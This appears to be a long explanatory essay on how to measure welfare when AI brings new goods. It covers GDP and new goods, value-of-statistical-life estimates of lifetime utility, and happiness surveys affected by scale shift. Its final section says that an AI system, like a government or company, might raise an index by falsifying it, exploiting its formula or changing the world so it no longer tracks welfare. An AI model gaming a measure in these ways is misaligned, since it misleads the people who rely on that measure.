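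Some goods may also remain in fixed supply. Trammell's candidates include natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths, aspects of governance and the human touch. He estimates a chance of about one in three that such a good permanently holds back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Most of these bottlenecks would disappear if governments banned the good. If nobody could rent a beach or pay for human labour, spending would go back to robot-made goods and GDP would grow explosively, but people would be worse off.

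In the other two-thirds of cases, his central guess is that growth peaks at a million to ten million times today's rate. He is very unsure of this, and his middle 50 percent range runs from ten times to a trillion times. That leaves a one-quarter chance of a peak below ten times today's rate even without a bottleneck. Combining the cases gives

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

His median forecast is therefore that growth peaks at about ten times its current rate. This figure is sensitive to the assumed chance of a bottleneck. If that chance were one in five, the same sum would give 40 percent, and the median could jump to thousands of times today's rate, because so much of the remaining probability is on enormous growth rates.

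Trammell says that if a flood of new goods kept GDP growth slow, it would be absurd to conclude from this that AI had changed little. But he doesn't recommend going back to fixed prices. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP measured at old prices would rise enormously, though people would gain little. He would choose different measures for different questions, such as energy use for how fast humanity is using up the universe's resources, and the value of a statistical life for how well people live. He allows that GDP growth may be a fair proxy for how fast the world feels like it is changing.

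### How much rests on the assumptions

The ceiling on satisfaction turns out to matter less than how quickly people tire of extra units. In the following table food still grows by 5 percent a year and quartets by 1 percent, and only the satisfaction formula changes:

| Satisfaction from a quantity c | Ceiling? | Food's share in the long run | GDP growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| c/(1 + c) | Yes | 0% | 1% |
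| ln(1 + c) | No | 50% | 3% |
| √c | No | 100% | 5% |

With the logarithm there is no ceiling, but growth still falls from 5 to 3 percent when quartets arrive. With the square root, people are so willing to take extra food instead of music that spending gradually shifts back to food.

Engel's law suggests that people tire quickly of food. The evidence for a ceiling on the value of whole collections of goods is mostly thought experiments. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, argues that unlimited amounts of everything on sale in London in 1500 would be worth less to a typical person than enough of what is on sale there today. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, repeats an example from Trammell and Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure now, and no number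 of extra carriages would have saved him. This is good evidence that new goods can do what more of the old ones can't, but it doesn't show how fast new goods grow.

The quartet result depends on quartets growing slowly. If they grew by 10 percent a year instead of 1, food would be the scarcer good in the long run. GDP growth would rise at first and then return to 5 percent, so it would never be lower than without quartets. Many real inventions, such as electric light, video recorders and computers, became cheap quickly, and Trammell himself points out that semiconductors grow faster than musical performances. The free-goods economy doesn't need new goods to grow slowly, because all its goods follow the same path at different times. But it supports a weaker conclusion, that measured growth can stay flat during enormous progress.

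### Steady growth without exponential progress

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023), the Osaka economist Ryo Horii reaches a similar conclusion while trying to explain why American GDP per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1830. Most theories of long-run growth assume that the quantity, quality or variety of goods increases exponentially. That can continue only if past discoveries help new research by exactly the right amount, which studies of research productivity don't support. To produce steady GDP growth, Horii's model requires only a steady flow of new goods that get cheaper relative to newer ones, with limited spending on very old goods.

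His simplest example is an economy that invents one medicine per period, each for a different disease. A medicine costs 2 when it is new, 1 in the next period and nothing after that:

| Medicine | Price now | Quantity last period | Quantity now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One period old | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two periods old | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Older | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At today's prices, current output is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and last period's output is worth 1. GDP has grown by 300 percent, and it grows at the same rate in every later period. After ten periods it has risen about a million-fold, while doctors can treat ten more diseases.

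GDP growth understates progress in Horii's full model. The extra income that people would value as much as a moment's progress grows faster than GDP, because GDP misses part of what they gain from new goods. No one today, however rich, can live as well as an ordinary person two periods from now, who will have medicines that don't exist yet.

Suppose that, in the full model, research becomes permanently 10 percent more productive. The economy eventually introduces 10 percent more new goods each year than it otherwise would, and satisfaction rises faster from then on. GDP growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate. GDP ends up higher than in a future without the change, so it may still rank the two futures correctly, but its long-run growth rate is the same in both. Horii notes that this result depends on his simple assumptions, and that long-run growth could respond if,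 for example, research also helped producers improve existing goods.

GDP can also keep rising while people's satisfaction stays constant. This can happen in a version of the model where goods go out of fashion, because spending moves to newer goods whose prices have further to fall. Advertising that makes new goods look better than they are would raise measured growth.

The steady American record fits both Horii's theory and the older ones, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Records of individual goods are more useful. Trammell cites James Bessen (2018), who found that several important kinds of goods took a growing share of spending as they became more abundant, then a shrinking share once people had nearly enough. The free-goods economy depends on this pattern, and Trammell tentatively suggests that the pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

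### What GDP's defenders can reply

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends GDP by noting that people in richer countries live longer, lose fewer infants, get more schooling and report higher life satisfaction. Similar links appear across European regions and across American cities. The institute adds that GDP probably errs mainly by understating progress, because it misses much of the value of new goods.

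Trammell can accept nearly all of this. If measured growth understates improvement, it can still rank futures in the wrong order, because the understatement may be largest in the future with the most new goods.

Governments have chosen different policies, and people in countries that grew faster have generally ended up with better lives. Defenders could cite this as evidence about the alternative paths open to one country, and for most policies, such as a trade reform or a new port, it is good evidence. But comparing countries is a poor guide to a choice between technologies that would lead the whole world to invent different things. Countries at any one time draw on much the same stock of inventions, so they differ mainly in how much they can afford of goods that already exist.

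Over a few years the list of goods changes little, and GDP remains useful even for studying AI. Jones co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then. Trammell's objection is much stronger against a forecast that runs for decades after full automation. Even growth of 30 percent a year for 25 years would multiply GDP about 700-fold, and nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy.

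## Measuring welfare by what people pay to stay alive

Trammell and Jones propose measuring progress by how much money people will give up to reduce their risk of death. This requires neither a price index nor a list of what people buy. Someone whose life has improved has more to lose by dying, whether the improvement came from antibiotics, string quartets, cleaner air or political freedom.

Wages are the usual evidence for the value of a statistical life (VSL). *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives an example in which workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Ten thousand of these workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and one more of them would be expected to die, so the VSL is $10 million. This is a price for small risks, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

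### From a wage premium to a growth rate

Let W be the satisfaction a person expects from the rest of her life, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. Let u′ be the satisfaction she gets from spending one more dollar. An extra risk p of dying now costs her p × W, and an extra m dollars gives her m × u′. If the money exactly makes up for the risk, the two are equal, and

VSL = m/p = W/u′

A high VSL can therefore mean that life is very good or that an extra dollar matters little. Multiplying the VSL by u′ would give W, which Trammell and Jones call lifetime utility. Nobody can observe u′, but people's saving shows how fast it changes.

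Suppose the person can earn 5 percent interest, and counts satisfaction a year from now as worth 1 percent less than satisfaction today. This 1 percent is her rate of time preference. If she already saves as much as she wants to, spending a dollar now and spending $1.05 next year are equally good in her eyes. An extra dollar next year must then bring her about 4 percent less satisfaction than an extra dollar today. With i for the interest rate and ρ for time preference, the general rule, known as the Euler equation, is

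growth of u′ = ρ − i

Since W equals the VSL times u′, their growth rates add up:

growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

If the VSL grows by 6.0 percent a year, time preference is 1 percent and the interest rate is 4.7 percent, lifetime utility grows by 2.3 percent a year.

All these figures can be in current dollars, because subtracting inflation would lower the growth of the VSL and the interest rate by the same amount. Even a badly wrong price index would therefore not change the answer. The formula also lets the link between spending and satisfaction change from year to year, whereas Jones and Klenow had to apply one set of tastes everywhere.

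### America since 1940

Trammell and Jones estimate that the lifetime utility of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The conventional method, which applies a fixed formula for satisfaction to official consumption growth, gives roughly a doubling. In that formula, each extra dollar of real consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before, whatever new goods are invented. Trammell and Jones think new and better goods explain much of the gap, though they call their calculation "just suggestive".

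They use two VSL series. One assumes that the VSL rises with income. The other takes its figures for 1940 to 1980 from Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, and its figure for 2024, $13.7 million, from the Department of Transportation. A preliminary version of the work, which Trammell and Jones presented in March 2026, breaks the second series down by period. All figures are percentages a year, with time preference set at 1 percent:

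| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–60 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–70 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–80 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

Compounding these rates gives an 8.7-fold rise by 1980, then a fall of about a fifth. The difference in growth between the 1950s and the 1960s may be an artifact of the data. In Costa and Kahn's preferred sample, 1960 is the only year in which the estimated wage premium for danger is not clearly different from zero. If their 1960 figure is too low, growth looks too slow before that year and too fast after it.

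The fall since 1980 is also doubtful, because it compares one research team's estimates for young men with a government figure for everyone. Trammell had worried earlier that combining the two would teach us little, since different methods give such different values. For example, Dupuy and Galichon (2023), in *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity*, used a model of how workers and jobs match to estimate the American VSL at $6.3 million in 2017. Halving the 2024 figure would turn the fall of a fifth into an implausible fall of 60 percent.

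### What one percentage point does over 84 years

An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the result for 1940–2024 by a factor of 2.3. The interest rate is the hardest to settle. Treasury bills are so safe and easy to sell that people accept a low return on them, so Trammell and Jones add one point to the bill rate in their main calculation. The March version shows what other choices would do to the series based on income:

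| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

The final paper confirms the last row. With a rate four points above the Treasury bill rate, measured lifetime utility falls by more than half. Few people think Americans were twice as well off in 1940, so one could reject such a high rate on those grounds. But that would mean choosing the interest rate to fit a prior belief about progress, and the method would no longer provide independent evidence of progress.

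The gains before 1980 are less sensitive to assumptions about returns and time preference. Trammell assumed a hypothetical risk-free asset that doubles in value every decade, a return of about 7 percent a year, and set time preference to zero. Lifetime utility still rose by 61 percent between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46 percent by the conventional method.

How fast the VSL rises with income matters about as much as the interest rate. Costa and Kahn found that a 1 percent rise in income per head raised the VSL by 1.5 to 1.7 percent. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, pooled many studies and found only 0.5 to 0.6 percent. In the March version, a figure of 1.3 percent gives a 21-fold rise in lifetime utility since 1940, and 0.7 percent gives hardly any rise. These two results are consistent with each other only if the calculation uses income in current dollars,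 which treats inflation as if it made people richer. With income adjusted for inflation, the range would narrow to roughly three- to eightfold.

The formula also assumes that savers can buy fair annuities, contracts that pay survivors a higher return out of the savings of those who die. *Mortality Risk Insurance and the Value of Life*, by Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, calls full use of annuities conventional but unrealistic as an assumption. Without annuities, a saver has to allow for the chance of dying before she can spend the money, which has the same effect as a higher rate of time preference. Removing annuities from the formula adds about a percentage point to annual growth, and the fivefold rise becomes nearly 13-fold.

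### Do wages show what workers think their lives are worth?

Costa and Kahn ran a regression much like the one for dresses in Sears catalogues, with workers in place of dresses and the death rate in each worker's industry in place of silk. They used census records of full-time male workers aged 18 to 45, and allowed for schooling, race, marital status and location, among other things. In one version for 1980, each extra death per million hours of work went with an extra $5.66 an hour in wages. Over a million hours, employers would pay $5.66 million more and one more worker would die, so the VSL is $5.66 million. When they also allowed for non-fatal injuries, the estimate fell to about $4.2 million.

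The wage premium equals the value workers put on their lives only if they know the risks, compete in a free market and share the same tastes for money and safety. Critics doubt most of these assumptions. Dorman and Boden, in *Risk without reward* (2023), call wage compensation for hazardous work a myth. Payson, Dwyer and Payson, in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* (2026), point out that governments pay epidemiologists and engineers to discover dangers at work, which would be pointless if workers already knew them. They add that people desperate for a job may accept danger for low pay, so dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones in some data. They also think taking the median of widely scattered estimates makes the VSL look much better established than it is.

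They also argue that the wage gap understates what workers require whenever employers hire fewer people as the premium rises. This and several of their other objections cast more doubt on the level of the VSL than on its growth. Trammell and Jones only need the estimates to be wrong by the same proportion over time. If every estimate since 1940 were half the true value, the growth rate would still be right.

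Workers' knowledge of danger has probably changed. Suppose miners in 1940 believed their work was half as dangerous as it was, and miners in 1980 knew the truth. The measured VSL would double between those years even if nobody's life had improved. Costa and Kahn argue that their trend is a lower bound because other errors bias it downward. For instance, workers now receive more of their pay as benefits, which a regression on wages misses, and workers' compensation replaces more of an injured worker's income than it did in 1940.

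Employers' market power seems to be a smaller problem. Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025), in *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that where few employers compete for workers, wages are lower but the VSL is not, because danger raises pay by a larger percentage.

Payson and colleagues also object that nobody would accept a large chance of death for a proportionally large payment. That is true, but the derivation uses only the price of a very small risk, so it doesn't depend on anyone accepting such a trade.

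### The value of being dead

"Five times better" only has meaning if death counts as zero. Index numbers for goods only rank baskets, but the VSL compares a whole life with its absence, which gives the scale a fixed point. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that this point could move. Suppose a believer in 1940 values the rest of her life at 100 and the heaven she expects at 80. She would lose only 20 by dying early. Her granddaughter, with exactly the same life but no belief in heaven, would lose 100, so the formula would show a fivefold improvement. A stronger wish to stay alive for the sake of one's children would have a similar effect.

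A fivefold rise also implies that a person who maximises expected lifetime utility, as the model assumes, would accept up to an 80 percent chance of immediate death to avoid living a 1940 life instead of her present one. Very few people would take that gamble, so at least part of the measured rise probably comes from something other than better lives. Trammell treats the result as weak evidence for several explanations: faster progress, overestimated growth in the VSL, a greater aversion to death, changed beliefs about risk, and a faster fall in the value of spending money than savers expected. He doubts any one of them could account for the whole gap.

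Time preference must also stay fixed. If people became more patient, they would give more weight to their later years, and lifetime utility would rise even though no year of life had improved.

### If death became rare or wages stopped mattering

No data cover such a world, so what follows is reasoning from the model. The VSL would still be defined after a large fall in the death rate, because a person can value a tiny change in a tiny risk, but it could no longer be estimated from wages. Costa and Kahn's method works only if some industries are more dangerous than others, and those differences were already shrinking. In 1940 the death rate was six times as high in mining as in manufacturing, and ten times as high in construction. By 1980 it was twice as high in mining and three times as high in construction.

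Lifetime utility would also depend much more on the rate of time preference, ρ, which economists can't observe directly. If every year of life is equally good and the yearly risk of death is δ, lifetime utility is one year's satisfaction divided by ρ + δ. With ρ at 1 percent, a medical advance that cuts δ from 2 percent to 0.1 percent raises lifetime utility from 33 to 91 times a year's satisfaction, a 2.7-fold increase. With ρ at zero, the same advance raises it from 50 to 1,000 times, a 20-fold increase.

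If people lived on something other than wages, economists could estimate the VSL from other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars or better medical care. This would work as long as money still bought something scarce. Trammell and Jones suggest that an extra dollar already brings the very richest people no satisfaction. For them u′ is zero and the VSL is infinite, so the product of the two is undefined.

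The method would become unreliable well before that point. If the VSL grew by 40 percent a year while the interest rate was 38 percent, the formula would show lifetime utility growing by 3 percent. Overstating the interest rate by a tenth would turn that growth into a decline.

New goods can lower the VSL while making people better off, as Trammell points out, if they raise the usefulness of an extra dollar by a larger factor than they raise lifetime utility. Suppose an invention raises lifetime utility from 100 to 150 and doubles u′ from 1 to 2. The VSL falls from 100 to 75. If savers had expected the invention, they would have saved more to spend later, interest rates would have been low, and the formula would give the correct answer of 150. If it took them by surprise, interest rates would not have reflected it, and the formula would show a 25 percent loss.

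Over many decades, pleasant and unpleasant surprises may roughly cancel out, so Trammell thinks historical interest rates give an unbiased estimate as long as savers' errors aren't all in the same direction. Surprises can't cancel out this way in a single transformation. Trammell and Jones hope that benefits of AI which GDP misses will show up as a higher VSL, but the VSL could fall instead if many new things to buy appear unexpectedly.

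## Happiness surveys and the shifting meaning of seven out of ten

Economists infer the value of life from wages because they can't observe satisfaction directly. Happiness surveys instead ask people how their lives are going. They require no prices, interest rates or lists of goods, so they seem well suited to comparing societies that consume very different things.

The most common question is about life satisfaction. Britain's statistical office asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and takes answers from 0 to 10. Another is the Cantril ladder, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril used in American interviews in 1959. People imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on. Some researchers instead prompt people by smartphone during the day to report how they feel at that moment.

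Momentary and remembered happiness can differ. *Which Moments Matter?* (2026), a paper on public transport, cites a smartphone study that measured both. An activity's length affected people's happiness at the time but not the happiness they recalled, which depended disproportionately on the most intense moments and the end. People may therefore remember a long, dull train journey as better than it was if the last ten minutes were pleasant.

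Unlike income, a score out of ten has a maximum, whatever the survey question. Americans' average position on the ladder was 6.58 in 1959, so it could never rise by more than 52 percent from that level. What people mean by the best possible life, the top of the ladder, can also change. The economist Angus Deaton called the best possible life "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards".

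### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet average happiness hardly changes over decades of economic growth. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008, using data from many more countries. They found that happiness rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them, and that economic growth usually goes with rising happiness. They also argued that changes in the survey questions had hidden a rise in happiness in Japan.

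The dispute continues. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that the happiness series in the 2025 *World Happiness Report* are flat for most rich countries and for some fast-growing poorer ones, such as India and Bangladesh. The paradox doesn't appear in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

The argument is hard to settle partly because the expected rise is small. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) analyse ladder answers from 1.2 million Americans. Other things equal, an increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of income goes with a rise of 0.40 steps. American GDP per head almost tripled between 1959 and 2008, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the average answer should have risen by roughly 0.44 steps. It rose by 0.7, from 6.58 to 7.28, but the increases came when the data switched from one series of polls to another.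 From 1959 to 1989, before any switch, the average fell from 6.58 to 6.44. Sampling error is only about 0.05 in each figure, too small to explain why the expected rise is missing.

### Three explanations for the same answer

Suppose a woman's income doubles over twenty years, and she rates her happiness 7 out of 10 at both the beginning and the end. Perhaps the money never made her feel better, or longer working hours cancelled the benefit. Perhaps the money made her happier for a while, but her aspirations rose and the pleasure faded. Psychologists call this adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. Or perhaps she is happier now but expects more of a life before she calls it a 7. This last possibility is called a scale shift, rescaling or scale norming.

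If h is satisfaction, c is a person's circumstances and a is her aspirations, adaptation and scale shift can be written as:

- Adaptation: answer = f(h(c, a))
- Scale shift: answer = f(h(c), a)

Higher aspirations reduce the satisfaction itself in the first formula, while in the second they only change how she turns satisfaction into a number. Both formulas can produce the same flat series, and Prati and Senik say that no study has yet conclusively distinguished between them.

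There is good evidence that adaptation is often incomplete. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group did, although still above the middle of the scale. The study is often wrongly cited as showing that such people soon become as happy as anyone else.

Scale shift is easiest to see where there is also an objective measure. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, describes a study of Tongans who applied for New Zealand visas, which the government allocates by lottery. Two to five years later, the winners who had moved had higher incomes but placed themselves no higher than the losers did on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. When researchers asked where they had stood in Tonga, their answers averaged 0.75 steps lower. They knew they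 had become richer, but they were now comparing themselves with New Zealanders.

That ladder measured wealth, and people might not treat happiness the same way. Fabian therefore ran two surveys of his own, with about 280 and 1,050 respondents, designed to make faulty memory an unconvincing explanation for the results. He found that people can say their lives are getting better while giving the same life satisfaction score from one year to the next. He suggests that some of them run out of room on the scale. Someone who answers 8 and expects further improvement may keep answering 8, because a 10 would mean that life could get no better.

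### Grading the past on today's scale

American pollsters have often asked people where they stand on the ladder and where they stood five years earlier. In 1964 the average answer was 6.81 for the present and 5.92 for 1959, but people surveyed in 1959 had given an average answer of 6.58. Prati and Senik interpret most of this gap as a change of scale. They assume that people remember roughly how satisfied they were but rate that memory by present standards.

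Some of the gap could come from a general tendency to rate the past too low. To measure this tendency, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives, then asked them two weeks later to rate their lives as of two weeks before. The later rating was 0.12 steps lower on average. Standards can hardly change in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treat the 0.12 as memory error and add it back. With this correction, life in 1959 scores 6.04 on the 1964 scale, compared with 6.58 on the 1959 scale.

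That leaves two ways to express the 1964 average on the 1959 scale:

- If the whole scale moved up, it is 6.81 + (6.58 − 6.04) = 7.35.
- If the bottom stayed fixed and the steps became larger, it is 6.81 × 6.58/6.04 = 7.42.

Chaining nine such comparisons extends the series to 2004–08. If the scale moved up, satisfaction roughly doubles, and if the scale stretched, satisfaction rises about 2.5-fold, to 17.2 on the 1959 scale. The paradox disappears once the scale no longer has a ceiling.

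Calling the rise "2.5-fold" assumes that step 0 in 1959 meant no satisfaction at all. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, respondents on average put the point where they would be indifferent between life and death at 1.3, and the point of being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3. A rise from 6.58 to 17.2 is threefold if measured from 1.3 and more than ninefold if measured from 5.3.

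The bigger uncertainty is how accurately people remember their past satisfaction. In the version where the scale moves up, the total shift is 5.57 steps, after nine deductions of 0.12 to correct for people understating how satisfied they were five years earlier. If they understate it by about 0.74 steps instead, the whole shift disappears. Prati and Senik tried corrections of up to 0.6 steps and still found a clear rise in satisfaction. They also asked 557 British people to recall their income bracket from one and two years earlier, and the average error was no larger for the longer gap.

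But remembering an income is different from remembering a feeling. Easterlin argued that people asked about past happiness think of their past circumstances instead and judge them by present aspirations. A man who remembers a cramped flat may conclude that he was unhappy there, even if he wasn't. The two-week test could hardly detect this mistake, because few people's circumstances change in two weeks, but the mistake could be large over five years of economic growth. In an earlier paper, Prati and Senik themselves interpreted such gaps as errors of memory, and found that happy people tend to overstate how much their lives have improved.

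Prati and Senik offer several checks on the corrected measure. In a British panel of 990 people, it correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with answers to a direct question about whether life had become more or less satisfying over the past year. The ordinary change in satisfaction correlated at only 0.34. This support is weaker than it seems because, when the scale moves up without stretching, the corrected change is today's score minus the remembered score, apart from the constant for memory error. Both scores come from the same interview as the direct question, so the same faulty memory would affect both the corrected change and the answers to that question.

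The method gives more striking results in bad times. Ukrainians' average ladder score was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but their memories of 2018 imply that satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps on the old scale. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by the ordinary measure, but the corrected scores show a decline. War is very unlikely to have left Ukrainians as satisfied as before, so these cases are a reason to doubt that flat scores mean unchanged satisfaction. They don't show how large the correction should be, and the 2023 sample didn't include people who had fled Ukraine.

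Respondents also recognise that their standards change. In an American survey, 42 percent said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, and 20 percent said it had fallen. Prati and Senik conclude that adaptation and scale shift probably both play a part. They think American happiness rose, but they don't claim that it more than doubled.

### How dark is this circle?

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, study how people use rating scales with a method that doesn't rely on memory. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is, how curvy a line is, or how good someone's memory is, given a short description of that person's life. Each worker answered 18 of these calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100, along with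 questions about well-being.

The answers fit a simple pattern in which each person has a shifter, which raises or lowers all her ratings, and a stretcher, which spreads them out or pulls them together around a score of about 60. A one-standard-deviation increase in the shifter raises ratings by 7.9 points. For 95 percent of people, the stretcher lies between 0.4 and 1.6. If two people have the same shifter and the average respondent would rate the satisfaction of each at 75, the one with a stretcher of 0.4 answers 60 + 0.4 × 15 = 66, and the one with 1.6 answers 84.

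Adjusting for differences in how people use the response scale hardly changes which kinds of people report more life satisfaction, but it affects the results for anxiety more. It matters most for estimates of inequality in well-being. When Benjamin and colleagues allow for both scale use and random errors, the variance of well-being falls by more than half.

Similar differences exist between countries. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* uses descriptions of imaginary people to adjust the answers of older adults in ten European countries. Differences in how people used the scale explained much of the raw variation in satisfaction.

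Calibration questions could in principle detect a shift in how people use the scale, since a printed circle will be just as dark in fifty years. Nobody asked them in 1959, so they can't settle the argument about the past. They would also miss part of any future shift, because only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all the kinds of question Benjamin and colleagues tried. For example, if new medicines change someone's idea of the best possible life, she will probably still rate grey circles as she did before.

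### When relabelling reverses a comparison

Even if everyone always used the scale in the same way, their answers might show who is happier but not by how much, a problem shared by test scores for AI models. The step from 7 to 8 could be a larger or smaller change in happiness than the step from 3 to 4. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* points out that if the answers only rank people, it makes no sense to average them and call Finland the happiest country at 7.889.

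Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 how serious this can be. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in group A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. Replacing every level of happiness x with e^x keeps everyone in the same order but widens the gaps at the top.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
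| Average happiness | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share above 0 | 84% | 70% |
| Share above 3 | 2% | 7% |
| Average after relabelling | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Median after relabelling | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The new averages follow from the formula e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the old mean and σ the standard deviation. B now has the higher average because it has more very happy people, and the relabelling gives their happiness more weight. A survey with only a few possible answers can't show which version is right. It records only how many people fall between each pair of boundaries, and relabelling shifts the boundaries together with people's happiness values, so the counts stay the same.

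Bond and Lang concluded that some relabelling can reverse almost any finding from such scales. One reply is to compare medians, because relabelling never changes their order. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer instead use response times. People answer faster when their happiness is far from the boundary between two answers, so their speed partly indicates where they are within a category.

A relabelling also can't reverse the averages if one group has a larger share of people above every boundary. That would be true of A if A and B had the same standard deviation, so A's average would be higher under every relabelling.

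Kaiser and Lepinteur ask how extreme a relabelling must be to overturn real findings. They measure how uneven the steps between answers are, from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole range. They asked 1,127 British and American adults in an online survey to place the answers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they meant the answers to be. The average unevenness in the researchers' preferred sample was 0.17, and hardly anyone exceeded 0.5. About 36 percent had intended equal steps.

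They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. About 60 percent of them could change sign under some relabelling, but that share drops to 25 percent if unevenness can't exceed 0.2. Practically none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level reversed within that limit.

A limit of 0.2 is loose enough to allow each of the top five steps on a 0–10 scale to be four times as wide as each of the bottom five. The ranking of A and B can reverse within this limit, since B overtakes A if we replace x with e^(0.32x) or anything steeper. If one unit of happiness corresponds to two steps on the scale, this means making each step about 17 percent wider than the one below, an unevenness of only 0.15. A ranking is unreliable when the averages differ little and the spreads differ a lot, as they do here.

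The estimated size of an effect is also less certain than its sign. In the large American sample, if the steps between scores are equal, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With unevenness of up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

All these calculations assume that a higher answer means more satisfaction, which may not be true at the top of the scale. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) cites a study in which people who answered 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who answered 9. Some people may pick the end of the scale because it is simpler than choosing among eleven numbers. Kaiser and Lepinteur relabel the answers in the same way for everyone, so their results don't show whether a 7 in 2008 meant the same as a 7 in 1959.

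### Wants that shrink to fit

In the 1980s, Amartya Sen raised an objection that would apply even if surveys measured satisfaction perfectly. He argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want only what they can realistically get. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. A landless labourer or a wife with no say in her household may take pleasure in small comforts because constantly longing for more would be unbearable. If the wife rates her satisfaction 7 out of 10 and feels that satisfied, her answer is accurate, but Sen denies that it shows she is living well.

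Sen later gave an example from health. People in Kerala live longer than people in most other Indian states, yet they report much more illness than people in Bihar, where lives are shorter. He suggested that education and access to doctors make people in Kerala more aware of their illnesses. A doctor's test can reveal mistakes in how people report their health, but no comparable test can show that a contented person ought to be less content.

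Defenders of happiness surveys can reply that someone who has come to terms with hardship really does suffer less, and that outsiders shouldn't overrule her. This reply is strong when the surveys are used to learn how people feel, but weaker when they are used to decide whether to change people's circumstances, because resignation would then count as a reason to leave those circumstances as they are. Sen would judge lives partly by what people are able to do and be, including whether they can live to old age, read, or take part in public life. Someone then has to choose which abilities to include and how much each one matters, as with the Human Development Index.

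Happiness surveys are more reliable for comparing countries today than for comparing distant centuries. People in richer countries report higher satisfaction, so neither adaptation nor scale shift can be complete. This may be because television and migration give people in poor countries some idea of life in rich ones, so people in both imagine a similar best life at the top of the ladder. Nobody in 1800 knew what life would be like in 1992, so the best life they could imagine didn't include antibiotics.

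The Tongan migrants could compare two societies because they had lived in both, but nobody can live in societies two centuries apart. Even a time traveller would judge both by wants she had formed in one of them, and those wants might change after she moved.

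## What happens when an optimiser maximises the measure

Most evidence that GDP and happiness surveys track welfare comes from people who were not trying to raise the numbers. A government, company or AI system that sets out to maximise a measure may create situations unlike any in that evidence, and it benefits from finding ones that raise the measure even if they don't make people better off.

### Three ways to raise the number

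An optimiser can raise an index without improving anyone's life by falsifying the reading, exploiting the formula, or changing the world in ways that stop the index from tracking welfare.

The Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because their findings were unwelcome. Few governments go that far, but Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, found signs that autocracies exaggerate their growth. He compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night, which tends to rise with economic activity and which a statistical office can't edit. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same growth in lights, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth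 by about 35 percent, so they would report true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. At those rates, an economy that grew 52 percent over 21 years would be reported as having grown 75 percent.

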